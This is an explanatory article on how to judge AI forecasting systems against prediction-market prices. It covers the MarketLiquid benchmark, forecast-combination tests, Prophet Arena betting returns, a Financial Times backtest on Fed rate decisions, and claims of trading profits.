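ForecastBench's market questions include some with few traders, so Alur and colleagues built a test called MarketLiquid from more heavily traded markets. They took 322 markets on politics, economics and AI that closed in April and May 2025, and forecast each on five dates. Every market had been open for at least a week and had traded at least 5,000 contracts. That is still a modest threshold, since 5,000 contracts pay out at most $5,000 if each pays $1, as on Kalshi and Polymarket.

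The market price scored 0.1106 and the AIA Forecaster scored 0.1258, so the system's error was 14% higher. Compared with always forecasting 50%, the AIA Forecaster reduced error by 50% and the market price reduced it by 56%.

The system was closer to the outcome than the market price on 77% of the forecasts, but its average score was worse because its misses were larger. Moving every forecast away from 50% would tend to produce this pattern. In a separate trial of different language models, an OpenAI open-weight model scored 0.1076, better than the market price, but leaked search results affected 57% of the questions, and Alur and colleagues dismissed the score as a mirage.

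### Combining the forecast with the price

Losing to the price does not make a forecast worthless. To find out whether it adds anything, a tester can mix the two:

Combined forecast = (1 − w) × price + w × model's forecast

The model adds to the market price if combining the two, with a weight w above zero on the model's forecast, gives a better Brier score than the price alone on questions not used to choose w. If the best weight is zero, a person who already has the price can ignore the model. Economists call this a test of forecast encompassing.

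The mathematics is the same as for averaging a crowd. Let D be the mean squared gap between the model's forecast and the price. Then

Combined score = (1 − w) × price's score + w × model's score − w(1 − w) × D

Best w = ½ × [1 − (model's score − price's score) ÷ D]

The best weight is positive whenever D is larger than the model's deficit, so a less accurate model can still help if it disagrees with the price often enough and is right often enough when it does. The invented example below has four questions, with squared errors in brackets.

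| Outcome | Price | Model | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | 60% (0.16) | 90% (0.01) | 75% (0.0625) |
| no | 40% (0.16) | 10% (0.01) | 25% (0.0625) |
| yes | 70% (0.09) | 50% (0.25) | 60% (0.16) |
| no | 20% (0.04) | 50% (0.25) | 35% (0.1225) |
| Brier score | 0.1125 | 0.1300 | 0.1019 |

The model scores worse than the price, but their average beats both. The model had strong evidence on the first two questions, where the traders were unsure, and none on the last two, where the traders did better. D is 0.0775 here, so the best weight on the model is 39%, which would lower the score slightly further, to 0.101.

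A model also earns no credit on the test for copying the market price and adding random noise. The noise raises the model's Brier score by the average squared noise, which is also D, so the best weight on the model is zero.

### What the AIA Forecaster added

On MarketLiquid, Alur and colleagues found that the best combination gave their system a weight of 33% and the market price 67%. The combination scored 0.106 and the price alone scored 0.111, so combining them reduced the error by about 4%. They calculated the combination's score by leaving out each forecast in turn and fitting the weight on the others.

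The published numbers fit the formula. A weight of 33% and a deficit of 0.0152 imply a D of about 0.045, which means the system typically differed from the price by 21 percentage points. An equal-weight average of the two would have scored about 0.107, so a forecaster could have gained most of the benefit without knowing the best weight in advance.

The weight itself is much less certain. Its 95% interval runs from 12% to 47%. The formula for a regression gives a rough idea of why:

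Standard error of w ≈ √(price's Brier score) ÷ (typical gap × √number of independent outcomes)

With 322 markets this is about 0.09, which matches the width of the published interval. Counting all 1,610 forecasts as independent would give 0.04. So the interval seems to account for there being five forecasts per market. But markets that closed in the same seven weeks also shared political news, so the true uncertainty is larger.

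The estimated weight is noisier for systems that stay close to the market price. If a system typically differs from the price by 5 points, the standard error with 322 markets is about 0.37, so a 95% confidence interval extends about 0.7 on either side of the estimate. Ranking systems by this weight would therefore mostly reflect luck, though the test is useful for a single system with many forecasts.

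On ForecastBench's 76 market questions, the system got 87% of the weight when combined with the market price, with an interval from 42% to 100%. The combination scored slightly worse than the system alone (0.079 against 0.075), and Alur and colleagues concluded that the price added nothing to their system there. But the system had already seen the price, so the result shows only that adding it a second time didn't help. It doesn't show that the system would have done as well without it.

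A positive weight can also come from correcting the price's bias. If the prices were too close to 50%, as Le found in many Kalshi contracts, a program that moved every price away from 50% would get a positive weight without using any information about the questions. The AIA Forecaster's last step also moves forecasts away from 50%. Testers could rule this explanation out by first correcting the price for its past bias, then checking whether the model still improves on it. Alur and colleagues report no such check, so an unknown part of the 4% could come from recalibration. Recalibration is unlikely to explain all of it, because the 21-point gap indicates that the system did much more than stretch the price.

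### Sixty-four live markets

To avoid leakage altogether, Alur and colleagues also ran the system on open markets every night from 15 to 21 August 2025, without access to market prices. On the 64 markets that had closed by 26 August, the system scored 0.1002 and the market price scored 0.1111. Without its search tools, the system scored 0.3609, much worse than always forecasting 50%.

Alur and colleagues say that 64 markets are too few to distinguish the system's accuracy from the price's, and a rough calculation supports this. On the live markets, the system typically differed from the price by about 23 percentage points, so its lead or deficit on a single market has a standard deviation of roughly 0.15. With 64 markets, the margin of error on the average is about 0.037, more than three times the lead of 0.011. Reliably detecting a true lead of that size would take about 1,500 independent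 markets.

Few systems can expect a much larger lead. *Foresight Arena* (2026), which proposes a benchmark of AI forecasters on Polymarket, puts the possible advantage over a well-calibrated market at about 0.01 to 0.03. A tester would need around 1,800 markets to detect an advantage of 0.01, and about 200 to detect one of 0.03. The 64 markets were also the ones that closed within days of the forecast, so they can't show how well the system forecasts months ahead.

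Alur and colleagues compared the 1,750 forecasts on still-open markets with the market price instead of the outcome. The mean squared gap was 0.052 with search and 0.091 without it. They took the smaller gap as a sign of better forecasts, which it probably is, because prices are informative. But a program that copied the price would have a gap of zero, so this measure can't show whether a system adds anything to the price.

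These results are for o3, and OpenAI has since released much stronger models. The same test on a current system could give a weight well above 33%.

### A draw on interest rates

In July 2026, the Financial Times compared an AI forecasting system with the market and with superforecasters on the Fed's rate decisions, in a backtest starting with the November 2024 meeting. *Not So Fast*, by Good Judgment, describes the results. The AI system matched the market, and the newspaper wrote that "it at least does not perform worse".

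The system's written reasoning helps explain the draw. For the April 2026 meeting, it wrote that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers". A week before the September 2025 meeting, it listed Polymarket and the CME FedWatch Tool, which converts futures prices into probabilities, as its starting points. The newspaper concluded that the system lacked the judgment to see where the market was wrong.

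A program that submitted the market's probability would have tied too. If a system starts from the price and stays close to it, the gap D is close to zero, and the combination test can measure almost nothing. A more informative test would have been to run the system again with every market tracker blocked, and then check whether combining that forecast with the price improved on the price alone. The system's Brier score would probably have been worse, but the test would have shown its contribution.

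The test was also small. The Fed makes eight scheduled decisions a year, so there were only about 14 by July 2026, and many of them were hardly in doubt. Good Judgment's best example is September 2025, when the superforecasters gave a rate cut 100%, the market was in the low 90s and the AI system was briefly below 90%. The Fed cut, so on a day when the market was at 92%, the superforecasters' Brier score was 0.0064 better than the market's. If 92% had been the true chance, saying 100% would have worsened their expected Brier score by the same amount, and their log-score penalty would have been infinite if the Fed hadn't cut. Their longer record against the futures is better evidence of judgment than this one meeting.

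Good Judgment also argues that an AI system tied to market trackers cannot resist the market's overreactions the way superforecasters did after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023. That doesn't follow, because a forecaster can see the price and still disagree with it. The superforecasters on ForecastBench also saw prices. The Financial Times found that this system didn't profit from disagreeing with the price, which leaves open whether a better one could.

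### Prophet Arena's betting returns

Researchers at the University of Chicago compare models with the market by calculating what their forecasts would return as bets. Their platform, Prophet Arena, collects live questions from prediction markets and gives the models a fixed set of news sources. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) defines a model's "average return" as its average payout from betting $1 on each market. The dollar buys "yes" or "no" contracts, whichever have the higher expected payout according to the model's forecast. If a "yes" contract costs 40 cents and the model gives "yes" a 50% chance, $1 buys 2.5 contracts with an expected payout of $1.25. An average return of 1.0 is break-even.

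The paper reports "promising market returns" and small calibration errors for many models. The baseline for returns is what a bettor with no information would get, which is slightly below the break-even value of 1.0. If "yes" costs 52 cents and "no" costs 50, and the event has a 51% chance, a dollar bet on either side returns about 98 cents on average.

Average return depends only on which side of the price the forecast falls. When both contracts cost 50 cents, forecasts of 51% and 99% lead to the same bet and payout but very different Brier scores. A model can therefore have a good return and poor probabilities, or the reverse.

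Bets on long shots make returns noisy. The University of Chicago gives the example of a football match in which OpenAI's o3-mini gave Toronto a 30% chance and the market 11%. Toronto won, and the bet returned nine times the stake. One match can't show which estimate was better, and even 100 such bets would not settle it. If the market price were right every time, the bettor would expect 11 wins and break even, but about one time in five would get 14 or more wins and a return of at least 1.27 times the total stake.

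Under a different betting rule, profit depends directly on the result of the combination test. A trader buys one contract on the event for every percentage point by which the model's forecast is above the price, and one contract against it for every point by which the forecast is below. Before costs, the average profit per market is 100 × w × D dollars, where w is the best weight on the model, so the trader makes money on average if and only if w is positive.

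For the AIA Forecaster on MarketLiquid, this comes to about $1.50 per market on an average purchase of at most 21 contracts, which is at least 7 cents per contract. If the true weight were 12%, the bottom of its interval, the profit could be as low as 2.5 cents per contract. Fees and the gap between buying and selling prices could then cancel it. The calculation also assumes that the trader could buy at the recorded price, which is realistic for 21 contracts but not for 21,000.

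### Trading profits as evidence

Some developers cite their earnings instead of benchmark results. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026) reports a founder's claim that their AI system turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months.

Luck is a poor explanation for a gain of that size. In a fair game, the chance of turning $35 into $2 million is at most about 1 in 57,000 with any betting strategy, and fees lower it further. If 1,000 people had tried, the chance that any of them succeeded would still be under 2%. It would take tens of thousands of attempts to make one such gain unsurprising. The evidence that the gain happened as described is weaker, because it rests on the founder's word. An outsider would need the full record of deposits and trades to rule out added money or other accounts that lost.

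Selective reporting matters more for ordinary gains. Another founder in the same article claimed to beat the stock market by 25% with a portfolio designed not to depend on the market's direction, though the article notes that this could be luck. If such a portfolio's return typically varied by 20 points a year relative to the market, a manager with no skill would beat the market by 25 points about one year in ten. Among ten companies with no skill, an average of one a year would do this well, and that company would have the most reason to talk about its results.

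A genuine profit also measures something narrower than forecasting accuracy. Traders choose their bets, so they can skip every question on which the price is right, while a benchmark scores them on every question. They may also profit by acting on public news minutes before the price moves. Astral Codex Ten suggests that AI systems earn money partly because they can check hundreds of markets a week for small errors that a person would need hours to find. A system could do this well and still be less accurate than the price on a heavily traded election.

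Thin markets limit such profits, because only a few thousand dollars may be available before a trader's own orders correct the price. When Astral Codex Ten asked the founder whether the system could repeat its result over the next seven months, the founder said no, because it had already taken the easy money and rivals with similar systems were competing for the rest. Its past profit is therefore evidence about past prices rather than current ones. Decker's results suggest that the remaining mispricing may not be limited to small markets, since markets with more money in them were not systematically more accurate.
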